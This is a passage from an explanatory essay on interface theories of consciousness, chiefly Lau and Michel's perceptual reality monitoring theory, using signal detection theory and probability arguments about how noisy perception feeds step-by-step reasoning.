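# Consciousness as an interface between perception and symbolic reasoning, and the objection from good old-fashioned AI

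## Perception, symbolic reasoning and the two senses of consciousness

According to an interface view of consciousness, a perceptual state is conscious because of how it passes from perception to reasoning and belief. Suppose a woman walking home at dusk sees a low, dark shape beside the path. The light is poor, and the activity in her visual system differs only slightly from what it would be if the path were empty, but she still sees something. She comes to believe that an animal is there, reasons that it may be the neighbour's dog, which bites, and crosses the road.

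She first receives a faint, noisy signal and later reasons about dogs and roads. Interface theorists place consciousness at the passage between the two. On their account, she experiences the shape because the signal got through, in the right way, to whatever forms her beliefs. If the signal had not got through, she might have stepped around the shape without consciously seeing it.

The best-developed version is perceptual reality monitoring (PRM), the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau's theory that a perceptual state is conscious when a monitoring mechanism marks it as a reliable reflection of the world at present. In *BI 128 Hakwan Lau*, an episode of the podcast Brain Inspired, Lau described consciousness as the interface through which perceptual content bears directly on cognition, and added that people tend to trust whatever they consciously experience. *Conscious Access as Continuous-to-Discrete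 Translation* (Yang, 2026) offers a second version, which models conscious access as a translation of continuous sensory signals into discrete symbols. There are many other theories, and *Consciousness science* (Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth, 2025) cites a survey that found more than 200 approaches to explaining consciousness. Both PRM and Yang's model deal with the contents of consciousness, meaning what a person is conscious of at a given moment, rather than with what separates waking from coma.

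### First-order and higher-order states

A first-order perceptual state represents something in the world, such as the shape by the path or a red dot on a screen. A higher-order representation represents one of the system's own mental states. The first has a content like "there is a dog" and the second has one like "I am seeing a dog", though neither state needs to involve words.

Higher-order theories of consciousness grew out of the thought that people can perceive things without being aware of perceiving them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* gives the philosopher David Armstrong's example of a driver who "comes to" after some miles on automatic pilot. The driver must have been seeing the road, or the car would have crashed. Higher-order theorists say this seeing was not conscious because the driver was not aware of it. Under their transitivity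 principle, a conscious mental state is one whose subject is in some way aware of being in it. They explain this awareness as a higher-order representation of the state.

The higher-order representation need not itself be conscious. If it had to be, every conscious state would need another conscious state above it, without end. In an example from Cleeremans and colleagues, a person can consciously see a red chair without noticing any thought of the form "I am now seeing red". Theorists also require that the awareness not come from conscious inference. A man who infers from sessions with his psychiatrist that he wants his boss dead believes he has that desire, but he may not feel it. Some theorists think the higher-order representation is like a perception, and others think it is a thought. Those who think it is a thought disagree about whether it must actually occur or need only be ready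 to occur.

First-order theorists consider the extra layer unnecessary. For the philosophers Fred Dretske and Michael Tye, a percept is conscious when its fine-grained content is available to the processes that guide thought and action, and nothing else has to represent the percept. This comes close to an interface view, since it also makes consciousness depend on where content can go. An interface view can therefore be first-order or higher-order. PRM is higher-order. In *The perceptual reality monitoring theory*, Michel describes the monitoring mechanism as the "gateway" between perception and cognition, and its output as a higher-order representation that a given signal does or does not reflect the world at present. Yang, by contrast, presents the translation account as a competitor to higher-order theories.

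### Picture-like and sentence-like formats

The woman's percept and her reasoning also seem to differ in format, the way a representation carries its content. Jacob Beck explains the perceptual side with a mercury thermometer in a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews article on *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking*, a 2023 book by the philosopher Ned Block. The height of the mercury is a quantity that rises and falls with the quantity it represents, the temperature. Perception of brightness, weight or distance plausibly works the same way, with something in the brain, such as the firing rate of a group of neurons, rising and falling with the quantity it represents.

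Perceptual representations also resemble pictures in that their contents cannot be cleanly separated. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum give the example of a pink square in *The Best Game in Town*. In an image of one, the same part represents both pink and square, whereas in the sentence "That is a pink square object", one can delete "square" and keep "pink". Pictures also have no obvious way to express "or" and "not". On Block's view, the woman cannot see the shape as "a dog or a bush" or as "not a dog", though she can easily think either.

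Thoughts of that kind call for a sentence-like format, in which separate parts combine into structured wholes, as words do in a sentence. The parts are symbols: discrete representations that keep their identity across contexts and combine with others by rules. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" contain the same names in exchanged roles, and "John" stands for the same man in both. Because the parts hold still in this way, a rule can work on the form of a thought without regard to its subject. The woman might reason:

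- The shape is a dog or a bush.
- The shape is not a dog.
- So the shape is a bush.

The rule takes any two thoughts of the form "A or B" and "not A" and yields B, whatever A and B are about. To apply it, a mechanism only has to recognise "or" and "not" and establish that A is the same in both thoughts. The rule is badly suited to graded content. If "dog" meant something slightly more dog-like in one thought than in the other, the two thoughts would not share an A and the conclusion would not follow. The conclusion also does not record how good the evidence was, since "the shape is a bush" reads the same whether the woman had a clear view or a poor one.

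Good old-fashioned AI (GOFAI), the dominant approach in AI research from the 1950s into the 1980s, modelled thought as explicit rules applied to symbols. Its programs worked poorly in messy real-world situations, so readers may suspect that a theory that gives symbols a central place in the mind repeats an old mistake.

The mind does not divide neatly into graded perception and sentence-like thought. Beck points out that people think with images, as when they picture a desk in another corner of the office. Infants and animals plan and decide with little sign of logic, and much of their thinking uses graded magnitudes. Perception also seems to represent some things that do not come in degrees, such as the category of faces or the speech sound /da/. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues go further and look for sentence-like structure within perception.

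These doubts weaken interface views only to a limited extent. Such views require that some perceptual states pass to reasoning and belief while others do not, which could be true even if both perception and reasoning used pictures and sentences. Yang's version is more vulnerable because its explanation relies on the change of format, although Yang grants that the contrasts are idealized.

### Phenomenal and access consciousness

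The word "conscious" has more than one sense, and an interface view could be right about one and wrong about another. Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, drew the distinction that most of the later debate uses. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like for the subject to be in it. The dusk looks a certain way to the woman, and a headache feels a certain way to the person who has it. Block thought that no one could define this without circularity, and that one can only give rough synonyms and point to examples.

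Block calls a state access-conscious if, because one is in it, a representation of its content is poised for use as a premise in reasoning, for the rational control of action and for the rational control of speech. The speech condition is the least important, and Block does not treat it as necessary, since he wants to allow that chimpanzees have access-conscious states. Stoljar, in *In Praise of Poise*, takes "poised" to express a disposition, so the woman's percept can be access-conscious before she draws any conclusion from it.

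Phenomenal and access consciousness ordinarily occur together, so Block used unusual cases to separate them. Patients with blindsight have damage to the primary visual cortex and report seeing nothing in part of the visual field. When pressed to guess, some can still reliably tell whether a line there is vertical or horizontal. If their reports are right, they lack phenomenal consciousness of the line, and they also lack access consciousness of it, because they cannot use the information until they hear themselves guess. Block then imagined a "superblindsight" patient who has learned to prompt himself to guess. The knowledge that there is an X in his blind field pops into his mind, and he can reason from it and act on it, but he insists that there is nothing it is like to see the X. His perceptual state would be access-conscious but not phenomenally conscious. Block did not claim that any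 such patient exists.

For the reverse case, Block described a person deep in conversation who realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been pounding outside for some time. On his reading, the person experienced the noise all along but gained access to it only at noon. The example is less decisive than it looks, because one could reply that the person did not experience the noise until noon, or that the noise was accessible throughout, since something can be poised for use without being used.

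Block aimed to show that several writers had wrongly inferred from blindsight that the function of consciousness is to make information usable. Blindsight patients lack consciousness of a stimulus and also fail to use information about it in reasoning and deliberate action. But they lack both kinds of consciousness, and the lack of access is enough to explain why they don't use the information, so their case doesn't yet show what experience does.

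The point applies directly to interface views, because Block developed it around an early model with the same structure. In a 1989 diagram by the psychologist Daniel Schacter, a box labelled "phenomenal consciousness" stood between specialised modules, such as those for faces or words, and an executive system that controls reasoning and action. Block used the diagram without endorsing it. He allowed that experience might perform the function the diagram assigns to the box, and that the absence of experience might explain why blindsight patients have no access. This hypothesis needs independent support, which the label on the box does not provide.

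A theory of which signals reach reasoning and belief is, almost by definition, a theory of access. It is also a theory of experience only if a further premise connects the two, and interface theorists differ on how much they want to claim. Yang sets phenomenal experience aside and explains only access. Michel goes further, holding that if a red dot activates a person's visual system but the monitoring mechanism fails to pick up the signal, the person does not consciously see the dot in any sense. Still, he distinguishes why some states are conscious from why they have their phenomenal character, the particular way an experience feels, such as how red looks. He says that PRM does not explain phenomenal character on its own.

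The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports considerable disagreement over whether a state can be phenomenally conscious without being available for use at all. If it cannot, an account of access at least describes something that every experience requires. Block thinks phenomenal and access consciousness are distinct, but he remarked that access consciousness is a good candidate for anyone who hopes to reduce phenomenal consciousness to something else.

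### Signal detection theory

Psychologists use signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions made in noise, to analyze whether a weak signal should count as real. Suppose we could measure, on a single scale, how strongly the woman's visual system responds as she looks at the path. The response varies even when the path is empty, because neurons fire spontaneously, and over many evenings the values form a bell curve. The values from evenings when a dog is there form a second bell curve, further to the right. In poor light the curves overlap, so a middling response could occur with or without a dog.

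Sensitivity, written *d′* and pronounced "dee prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. When both curves have the same width σ,

$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{signal}} - \mu_{\text{noise}}}{\sigma}.$$

A tutorial from UNSW notes that a value of zero means no sensitivity, so the response gives no information about whether a dog is there. The criterion is the signal strength above which a system treats a signal as real. On an evening when there is a dog, a response above the criterion is a hit and a response below it is a miss. On an evening when there is no dog, a response above the criterion is a false alarm and a response below it is a correct rejection.

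The table below shows the rates for three placements of the criterion when sensitivity is 1.5. The first column gives the criterion's distance above the centre of the noise curve, in standard deviations. Hits and misses are shares of the evenings with a dog, while false alarms and correct rejections are shares of the evenings without one.

| Criterion | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections |
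|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | 7% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 23% | 23% | 77% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 50% | 7% | 93% |

A low criterion catches nearly every dog but also detects many imaginary ones, while a high criterion detects few imaginary dogs but misses many real ones. No criterion eliminates both errors while the curves overlap. Sensitivity is the same in every row, and an experimenter can calculate it from behaviour as *d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate), where *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations. The middle row gives 0.75 − (−0.75) and the bottom row gives 0 − (−1.5), both of which equal 1.5.

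Two people can therefore have equally good eyes and disagree about what is on the path. A woman whom the dog has bitten may do well to lower her criterion, since missing the dog would be worse for her than a needless detour. The answer "I saw nothing" is also ambiguous in an experiment, because the signal may have been weak or the criterion high. In the textbook setting, a person applies the criterion when deciding whether to say yes. On PRM, a mechanism in the brain applies something like a criterion to the brain's own signals, before the person has formed any belief about what is there.

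## How a filter between perception and belief would work

On PRM, the brain has to test its own signals because activity in the sensory areas does not show what caused it. Michel points out that neurons fire for many reasons other than the presence of whatever they usually represent. Neurons that respond to faces sometimes fire spontaneously, and can do so as fast as when a face is in view. After people memorise five objects and wait ten seconds with nothing to look at, researchers can still tell from activity in visual areas which objects they saw and where. Expecting a stimulus can also activate its representation before it appears.

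The person should not believe that the thing is there in any of these cases. A belief-forming system that received only the content "face" could not avoid this mistake, because the content is the same whether a face or random firing produced it. Michel concludes that similar neural signals must sometimes affect belief differently, and that a mechanism between perception and belief, which he calls the discriminator, must sort them.

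A brain could sort its signals in this way without experiencing anything, so the need for sorting does not establish PRM. PRM adds the hypothesis that the sorting determines whether a perception is conscious. How plausible this is depends partly on the details of the mechanism.

### How the discriminator sorts signals

Many signals never reach the discriminator. Some are too weak or too brief, and others come from cells with no direct connection to it, such as the ganglion cells of the retina. The signals that do reach it can come from something in the world, from noise, or from top-down activity, which other parts of the brain produce in sensory areas when a person imagines, remembers or expects something.

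Michel thinks the most important cue is probably the signal-to-noise ratio, meaning how far current activity departs from the usual level of noise. On Brain Inspired, Lau gave the example of neurons tuned to red that fire 50 times a second. If that is their baseline, the discriminator should ignore the activity and the person should see nothing red. If it wrongly treats the activity as above baseline, the person hallucinates.

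The discriminator therefore needs an estimate of the noise, and a wrong estimate can cause many errors. Suppose the baseline averages 40 hertz with a standard deviation of 5, and the discriminator accepts anything more than 1.5 standard deviations above the average, or 47.5 hertz. Noise alone passes 7% of the time. If the neurons become more excitable and the baseline rises to 50 while the discriminator's estimate stays at 40, the criterion is half a standard deviation below the new average, and noise passes 69% of the time. If the baseline fell instead, the discriminator would reject real signals, which is how PRM explains blindsight. Michel doubts that any mechanism could track noise exactly across the whole perceptual system. He suggests that the discriminator relies on assumptions about how noise behaves, in which case its errors should follow a pattern.

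Voluntary control is another cue. If a signal changes when the person wants it to, the brain has probably generated it. The woman on the path can turn an imagined dog into a cat, but she cannot do this to the shape beside her. Control is not decisive, since she can also change what she sees by moving her eyes. Michel's last cue is predictability. Signals that the brain generates involuntarily are mostly less predictable than signals from the world. A real dog tends to stay where it was a moment ago, while random firing has no such continuity.

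Michel gives no rule for combining these cues. A faint shape at dusk may produce a weak signal that a person cannot control, while a vivid mental image may produce a stronger signal that they can control. Without weights for the cues, the theory does not settle how the discriminator should classify either signal.

According to Lau, the discriminator needs a model of the brain's own sensory activity, including its statistics, but not a model of the world. It works automatically. Later stages of thought can influence it, though Lau expects the influence to be weak. For example, years of drinking Scotch may change how it tastes, but merely thinking about Scotch does not immediately change the taste.

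### The analogy with generative adversarial networks

In *Is consciousness a battle between your beliefs and perceptions?*, Lau traces the idea of something like the discriminator to the philosopher John Locke, who believed that people have an inner organ for monitoring their own sensations. Locke's critics wondered why there would be a separate organ when the check could be built into the senses. According to Lau, this objection has led some philosophers to abandon higher-order theories.

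Lau's answer draws on generative adversarial networks (GANs), a machine learning technique in which two neural networks train against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator distinguishes them from real ones. Training rewards the discriminator for detecting generated images and the generator for producing images that the discriminator mistakes for real ones, so improvement in one drives improvement in the other. Lau compares them to a forger and an art expert. Michel took the word "discriminator" from this technique and treats the sensory systems as the generators.

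A brain benefits from generating its own sensory activity. If it can produce the activity that a cat would cause, it can predict what a cat will look like and test incoming signals against the prediction. Using the same neurons for seeing and imagining saves resources, but it makes their activity ambiguous. A discriminator, a separate network that checks the source of the activity, would let the brain share neurons without mistaking imagined cats for real ones. Engineers found such a network useful for reasons unrelated to consciousness, so Lau thinks evolution could plausibly have produced one too.

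The GAN analogy counters the objection that a separate monitor is a strange design, but it is weak evidence that brains contain one. A GAN's discriminator learns from images labelled as real or generated. No one labels the brain's signals, although the results of actions might serve as labels, as when someone reaches for an animal they seem to see and feels no fur. Engineers usually discard the discriminator once they have trained the generator, whereas PRM requires one that keeps working whenever a person perceives anything.

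### What the discriminator passes on

The discriminator's output must identify which signal it has classified. Michel proposes that it does so with a pointer, a symbol that refers to the place where a system stores a representation without copying it. If a program stores today's date at address 100, a pointer to the date contains only that address. Another part of the program can follow the pointer to read the date, which programmers call dereferencing.

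The discriminator's output combines a pointer to a first-order state with a classification of that state's source. If activity at address 101 represents a red dot, the output might mean "101 reflects the world as it is right now". If the discriminator attributes the activity to the brain itself, the output would instead mean "101 is internally generated". Either output is a higher-order representation, but it doesn't represent the dot's redness again, since the first-order state at 101 already does.

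For the woman on the path, the whole sequence would run as follows:

1. Light from the shape raises activity in her visual system.
2. The discriminator compares the activity with the noise it assumes and takes account of the other cues.
3. It sends her belief system a pointer to the activity, with the verdict that the activity reflects the world.
4. The belief system follows the pointer and retrieves the representation of a low, dark shape.
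5. She acquires a strong disposition to believe that she is seeing such a shape, and can begin to reason about dogs.

Michel says that a person consciously represents a feature when the discriminator monitors the relevant state and sends the belief system a pointer to that state. If the discriminator sends no pointer, the person represents the feature unconsciously.

### Why appearances survive contrary knowledge

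This sequence ends in a disposition to believe, which is weaker than a belief. In Lau's example, a performer at a magic show suddenly vanishes. The audience members know that he is probably hiding, but it still looks to them as if he has disappeared. Conflicting evidence doesn't usually persist like this. If five friends say it is raining and one weather website says it isn't, most people conclude that the website is wrong and forget about it.

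PRM explains the difference by the order of the stages. The knowledge that the performer is hiding belongs to the belief system, which comes after the discriminator. The discriminator works from the statistics of sensory activity, which are normal because the light really does come from an empty stage. It therefore keeps classifying the activity as reliable for as long as the audience looks. Their knowledge can stop them from believing that he has vanished, but it cannot remove their disposition to believe it.

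The discriminator correctly identifies the source of the signal in the magic trick but misidentifies it in phantom pain. Patients can feel pain in an amputated limb, and knowing that the limb is gone does not stop the pain. In both cases, the person cannot overrule the discriminator by reasoning. This independence is useful because it would also keep the woman from no longer seeing the dog merely because she wished it were a bush.

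Part of this has a simpler explanation. If perceptual systems cannot draw on a person's beliefs, their outputs will persist whatever the person knows, and no monitor is needed. But PRM better explains unconscious perception. Blindsight patients do not feel compelled to believe that a line is there, even when they guess correctly about it. PRM attributes this to the absence of a pointer, while the isolation of perception from belief alone would not predict a difference between conscious and unconscious signals.

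Lau also suggests that some other primates share this stubbornness, because magic tricks amaze and amuse them. He takes their reaction to show a tension between what they see and what they know. But amazement is not enough to show this, since an unexpected event could also surprise an animal that believed what it saw.

### Hamlet's problem

Perception also takes time, and a system that waits longer can collect more evidence. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called the question of when to stop thinking "Hamlet's problem." Michel applies it to perception, where the question is when to stop gathering evidence and settle on an interpretation. He suggests that the discriminator could also stop the gathering of evidence once a signal is reliable enough. Waiting may help when a signal is unclear, but not when it is unambiguous.

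Signal detection theory gives a sense of what the woman gains by waiting. Suppose she takes several glimpses of the path, each with the same sensitivity *d′*₁, and the noise in each is independent of the noise in the others. If her visual system averages *n* glimpses, the sensitivity of the average is

$$d'_n = \sqrt{n}\, d'_1.$$

If one glimpse at dusk has a sensitivity of 0.5, four glimpses give 1, nine give 1.5 and sixteen give 2. In daylight a single glimpse might give 1.5. A discriminator that required 1.5 would commit after one glimpse in daylight and after nine at dusk. Waiting for 2 at dusk would take seven more glimpses, during which the dog might reach her.

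In thick fog, a signal might never become reliable enough, so the system would also need a deadline or some way to weigh the value of more evidence against the danger of delay. Michel presents the proposal as speculative, but notes that it is compatible with experiments in which confidence seemed to affect how people accumulated perceptual evidence. Those results link confidence to the length of the search, but they don't show that the same mechanism determines what is conscious.

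Even if the discriminator solves Hamlet's problem in perception, it arises again in reasoning. After seeing the shape, the woman still has to stop thinking about what it might be and decide whether to cross the road.

### How much symbolic processing PRM needs

PRM needs some symbolic processing, because a pointer is a symbol. Either verdict can combine with a pointer to address 101 or to another address. The output therefore has a very simple sentence-like format, with two separable parts that resemble a subject and a predicate. Michel describes the verdict as information about how reliably a signal represents the world, so it can come in degrees.

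In *The Perceptual Reality Monitoring Theory of Consciousness*, the abstract of a talk, Lau describes first-order representations as analog and says that this matters for how experience feels. A pointer can refer to an analog representation without converting it, so the percept can stay as it is. Yang's account, by contrast, depends on such a conversion.

Besides the pointer, Michel's account requires a "general belief formation system" that can follow pointers, form beliefs about what it finds, and keep a disposition to believe something even when its other beliefs conflict with it. The system doesn't need a logic engine, meaning a mechanism that derives conclusions by formal rules. It could assign probabilities to possible situations instead. But a creature with only reflexes would not meet this requirement, because it would have no beliefs for the discriminator to influence.

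Lau's book *In Consciousness We Trust* (2022) appears to require only a little more. Michel cites it for an imagined robot with colour sensors and a belief system that is both general and "rational". A rational system should revise its beliefs in response to evidence and keep them reasonably consistent, but it could do so with probabilities. Closer To Truth's *Lau's Perceptual Reality Monitoring Theory* quotes a passage from the book that explains how an experience feels by its similarity to all other possible experiences. Similarity is a matter of degree and requires no further symbols.

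In his essay, Lau writes that conscious experience is "probably akin to a kind of logical inference". The perceptual signal indicates a cat, the discriminator classifies the signal as a true reflection of the world, and so the person sees a cat. But a gate that simply let approved signals through would produce the same result without applying any rule of logic. On Brain Inspired, Lau stressed that the monitoring is implicit, and that very young children and smart animals presumably do it too. He warned that when he puts the brain's operations into sentences, he does not mean that a little man sits in the prefrontal cortex reading them.

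Like PRM, the roboticist Benjamin Kuipers's account in *Consciousness* uses pointers of this kind. It explains the subjective character of consciousness by a stream of sensory and motor experience and symbolic pointers into that stream, which Kuipers calls trackers. Using trackers requires no more commitment to formal logic than PRM does.

### Imagery and recognised hallucinations

Mental imagery is a harder test for PRM. Back at home, the woman closes her eyes and pictures the neighbour's dog lying on her kitchen floor. There is something it is like for her to picture it, but she has no inclination to believe that the dog is there. The following claims cannot all be true:

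- A state is conscious only if the discriminator marks it as reflecting the world.
- Her image of the dog is conscious.
- The discriminator marks the image as internally generated.

Few people who have mental images would deny that those images are conscious. If the discriminator correctly classifies them as imagery, its approval cannot be what makes a state conscious.

Some defenders of PRM reply that the discriminator misclassifies conscious images. On their view, an image becomes conscious because the discriminator marks it, at least to some degree, as reflecting the world. The degree may depend on how vivid the image is. The woman at first takes the image at face value, then overrides it with other information, such as her knowledge that she set out to imagine a dog. Images that the discriminator correctly marks as imagined remain unconscious, on this view. Some evidence supports this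 reply. When people look for a very faint stimulus while imagining one, the imagined and external signals seem to combine in their judgments of whether the stimulus was real.

The reply fits poorly with two other parts of the theory. First, voluntary control is one of Michel's cues, so an image that the woman can move and recolour at will should be among the easiest signals to classify as internally generated. Second, PRM holds that approval disposes a person to believe something even when they know it is false. The performer still seems to have vanished after the audience has thought about it, but the woman feels no urge to step around the imagined dog. Defenders could say that faint approval produces a disposition too weak to notice, but they would then need some way to detect the approval other than the experience it is supposed to explain.

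Michel's wording allows a different answer. He says that a state is conscious when the discriminator outputs a pointer to it, and both "101 is internally generated" and "101 reflects the world as it is right now" contain a pointer. Read literally, this lets a mental image be conscious as an image. The pointer would make the state conscious, and the verdict would determine whether the person seems to see something or to imagine it. This would also help with reasoning. If the woman wants to plan tomorrow's walk by picturing the dog at its gate, her belief system needs both the image and the information that it is only an image.

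On this reading, the discriminator would have to output pointers to some internally generated signals and not to others, because noise, expectations and memories held in visual areas are also internally generated but usually remain unconscious. The theory was supposed to explain why they do, but Michel gives no rule for which signals get pointers. Being conscious would also no longer guarantee a disposition to believe, though Michel allows for this by saying only that monitoring "typically" leads to strong ones.

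PRM explains some hallucinations that people recognise as unreal well. For example, some people who have lost much of their sight see detailed figures and know that no one is there. The discriminator approves the signal by mistake, and the figures go on looking real even though the belief system contains better information. But a person may also have a hallucination that seems unreal from the start and does not incline them to believe it, which raises the same problem for PRM as imagery does.

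The pointer reading handles all these cases better, but it changes the theory. Approval now explains why people take what they see to be real, while consciousness depends on whether the discriminator refers a state to the belief system at all. PRM would still be an interface view, since an image still reaches reasoning through the discriminator. But it would need an account of which internally generated signals get a pointer.

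### Reasoning with circuits that also react

Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2025), in *On the evolutionary cognitive pressure for experiential awareness*, give a separate argument that brains must distinguish real from imagined input. Their argument concerns automatic reactions rather than beliefs. They define experiential awareness as the ability to identify a here and now, which includes telling the present from the past and representing oneself in the present. They take no position on whether this awareness is phenomenal.

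In this account, early animals only reacted. A harmful stimulus triggered withdrawal, and animals that withdrew survived more often. By about 200 million years ago, mammals had a neocortex, which let them simulate possible futures and choose the action that led to the best one. Evolution tends to reuse existing circuits, so the simulations ran partly on circuits that still triggered the old reactions. An animal that imagined a predator might have a full fight-or-flight response with no predator present.

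Sritriratanarak and Garcia write a reasoning entity as *R*/*P*, a reasoning process *R* that runs on a physical substrate *P*. Let *f* be a step in a simulation, such as perceiving an imagined threat, that would normally trigger an automatic reaction. They add a switch *c* that can block the reaction. In simplified notation,

$$\frac{R}{P} \xrightarrow[\;c\,=\,\text{on}\;]{f} \frac{R'}{P}, \qquad \frac{R}{P} \xrightarrow[\;c\,=\,\text{off}\;]{f} \frac{R'}{P'}.$$

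The reasoning advances from *R* to *R′* whether the switch is on or off, but the body reacts and changes to *P′* only when the switch is off. On this account, the brain may do this by tagging its symbols according to whether they may trigger reactions. The woman can then imagine the dog leaping at her and decide to cross the road without first jumping back from the imagined dog.

Sritriratanarak and Garcia's switch resembles the discriminator's verdict, but the reasoning process controls it, whereas PRM's discriminator works automatically before reasoning begins. They also define perception as translating sensory data into symbolic percepts, so their account includes symbols at a stage where PRM requires none.

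Sritriratanarak and Garcia conclude that experiential awareness is necessary for this kind of reasoning in animals. Their model supports only the weaker conclusion that a switch would solve the problem. A brain might instead solve it by keeping imagined signals too weak to set off reactions. Also, a switch that blocks reactions does not amount to a sense of here and now. A person's heart can race at the thought of danger, so the separation is imperfect, but Sritriratanarak and Garcia allow that the switch may only dampen reactions.

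They also infer that engineers could build machines of any degree of intelligence without experiential awareness, because machines need not inherit old reflexes. Without those reflexes, their reason for the tag would no longer apply, but the reason that motivates PRM would. A robot that used one network both to perceive and to imagine could still add an imagined dog to its beliefs about the room. Its designers could prevent this by storing simulated data apart from current data, but the robot would then keep track of which data describe the present. If it also represented itself in the present, as the reasoning entity in their model does, it would meet much of their definition of experiential awareness.

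## Why noisy inputs damage step-by-step reasoning

The discriminator rejects some real signals along with the noise, so a brain that relies on one must gain something to make up for the loss. Lau partly explained this gain on an earlier episode of Brain Inspired, where he said that the monitoring mechanism signals which first-order information the brain should broadcast and how that information should affect reasoning and belief. He did not explain, in that episode or his later one, why reasoning in particular should need this protection.

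An interface theorist could make the following argument. Perception can average many noisy readings, so the errors partly cancel. Step-by-step reasoning lacks this advantage, because one false premise can spoil the conclusion however good the others are. A brain that does both should therefore check its signals before reasoning from them.

### Chaining and averaging

Suppose that a conclusion needs *n* premises, that each is true with probability *p*, and that they are independent, so that learning whether one is true tells us nothing about the others. The probability that all of them are true is

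$$P(\text{all true}) = p^n.$$

Multiplicative error is the loss of reliability in a chain of steps that must all be right. If 20 premises are each 95% reliable, all 20 are true only about 36% of the time. If each is 99% reliable, the figure is about 82%. Those four percentage points would hardly matter for a single belief, but here they more than double the chance that the whole chain is right. To be 90% sure of all 20, each premise would need to be about 99.5% reliable.

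Everyday reasoning quickly comes to rely on many premises. Before the woman crosses the road, she may assume that the shape is the neighbour's dog, that the dog is loose, that it still bites, that it has noticed her and that no car is coming.

The product *p*ⁿ is the probability that every premise is true. The conclusion of a valid argument is at least that probable, and it may be much more probable, because it can be true even when a premise is false. The woman may be wrong that the dog has noticed her and still be right to cross, but then she is right partly by luck.

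Averaging works differently. If each of *n* readings of the same quantity has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the error of their average has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The average of 20 readings has an error less than a quarter as large as that of a single reading.

The difference also appears when each reading is of a different thing. Suppose the woman measures a stretch of path by counting paces, each 70 centimetres long, give or take 5. Some paces are too long and others too short, so the errors partly cancel, and after 20 paces she has gone 14 metres with a typical error of about 22 centimetres, or less than 2%. Now suppose her route home has 20 junctions and she takes the correct turning at each with probability 0.95. She can't make up for a wrong turning at the fourth junction by what she does at the ninth, and she gets home without a mistake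 only 36% of the time.

Noise that does little harm in perception can therefore ruin a chain of reasoning. A filter fits naturally between the averaging in perception and the step-by-step reasoning, roughly where PRM has its discriminator.

### What a filter gains and what it costs

The bell curves of signal detection theory show how much a filter could help. Suppose that noise produces responses with a mean of 0, that real things produce responses with a mean of 2, that both curves have a standard deviation of 1, and that the two sources are equally common. The woman reasons from ten of the responses that her filter accepts. If *H* is the hit rate and *F* is the false-alarm rate, the share of accepted responses that are real is

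$$P(\text{real} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{H}{H+F}.$$

The probability that all ten are real is this share raised to the tenth power. The last column of the table gives the average number of responses the filter must examine to accept ten.

| Criterion | Real signals kept | Noise accepted | Share of accepted responses that are real | Probability that all ten are real | Responses examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
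| No filter | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0.001 | 10 |
| 1 | 84% | 16% | 84% | 0.18 | 20 |
| 2 | 50% | 2% | 96% | 0.64 | 38 |
| 3 | 16% | 0.1% | 99% | 0.92 | 125 |

With no filter, the woman almost never has ten true inputs. A criterion of 1, halfway between the two means, makes the fewest mistakes and would be best for a single decision in which a miss and a false alarm were equally bad. It is too lenient for a chain of ten, because the probability that all ten inputs are true is only 0.18. A criterion of 2 raises that probability to 0.64, but the filter then misses half of the real signals and has to examine nearly twice as many responses to collect ten inputs.

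These figures are probably generous, because they assume that noise is no more common than signal, and Michel describes noise as omnipresent in the nervous system. If noise were ten times as common as signal, ten inputs would all be real only 2% of the time with a criterion of 2, and 44% of the time with a criterion of 3.

A brain can also improve the signals before it filters them. If it averages four independent readings for each response, the standard deviation of each curve falls from 1 to 0.5. If the sources are again equally common, a criterion of 1 then keeps 98% of the real signals, and all ten accepted signals are real with probability 0.79. Both figures are higher than with a criterion of 2 on single readings. But averaging takes more time, because the brain needs four readings for every response it judges.

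A stricter filter makes the woman's positive premises safer but her negative ones less reliable. The inference "a dog or a bush, not a dog, so a bush" needs a negative premise, and she may be tempted to infer one when the filter rejects a response. With a criterion of 2, about a third of the rejected responses come from real things, so concluding "nothing is there" from a rejection would be right only 66% of the time, compared with 84% at a criterion of 1.

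The neuroscientist Steve Fleming has proposed a model that could help with this. He said on the Brain Inspired podcast that he thinks the brain actively represents the absence of content, so seeing nothing is more than a failure to pass something on. Such a system could have a separate criterion for absence. In the example, it might report "nothing there" only when the response is below 0, which would make these reports 96% reliable. But it would have to leave almost half of all responses undecided, as people do when they say they aren't sure.

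### Interruptions

The computational neuroscientist Edmund Rolls makes a similar argument for a strict criterion, but it is about the time lost to interruptions rather than the truth of the inputs. In *Neural Computations Underlying Phenomenal Consciousness* (2020), he suggests that conscious processing is slow and serial because it involves operations on symbols, so interrupting it for a signal that is probably noise would be harmful. A high threshold for awareness prevents most of these interruptions, while weaker signals can still guide behaviour by other routes.

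The same multiplication applies to interruptions. Suppose a train of thought takes 20 steps, and at each step one burst of noise from the example above could interrupt it. The woman finishes undisturbed only 3% of the time with a criterion of 1, compared with 63% with a criterion of 2 and 97% with a criterion of 3. She needs a high criterion even if she would never believe the false signals, because they would still make her lose her place.

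Rolls cites masking experiments as evidence for the high threshold. In these experiments, a second image follows the first so closely that people often fail to see the first. When faces appeared for 16 milliseconds and a mask followed immediately, people did not consciously perceive them but could identify them better than chance. In macaques, this sequence made neurons in the inferior temporal cortex fire for about 30 milliseconds. When the mask was delayed by 20 milliseconds, the neurons fired for about 50 milliseconds, and people were more likely to see the face. The results fit the idea that awareness requires a stronger signal than identification. They do not show why, and protecting a train of thought is only one possible reason.

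### Independence, redundancy and correction

The case for a strict filter depends on how well *p*ⁿ describes real reasoning. Multiplying is correct if the premises are independent, or if each *p* is the probability of a premise given that all the earlier ones are true. Otherwise, the probability that 20 premises, each 95% reliable, are all true can range from zero, if no two errors ever occur together, to 95%, if the errors always occur together.

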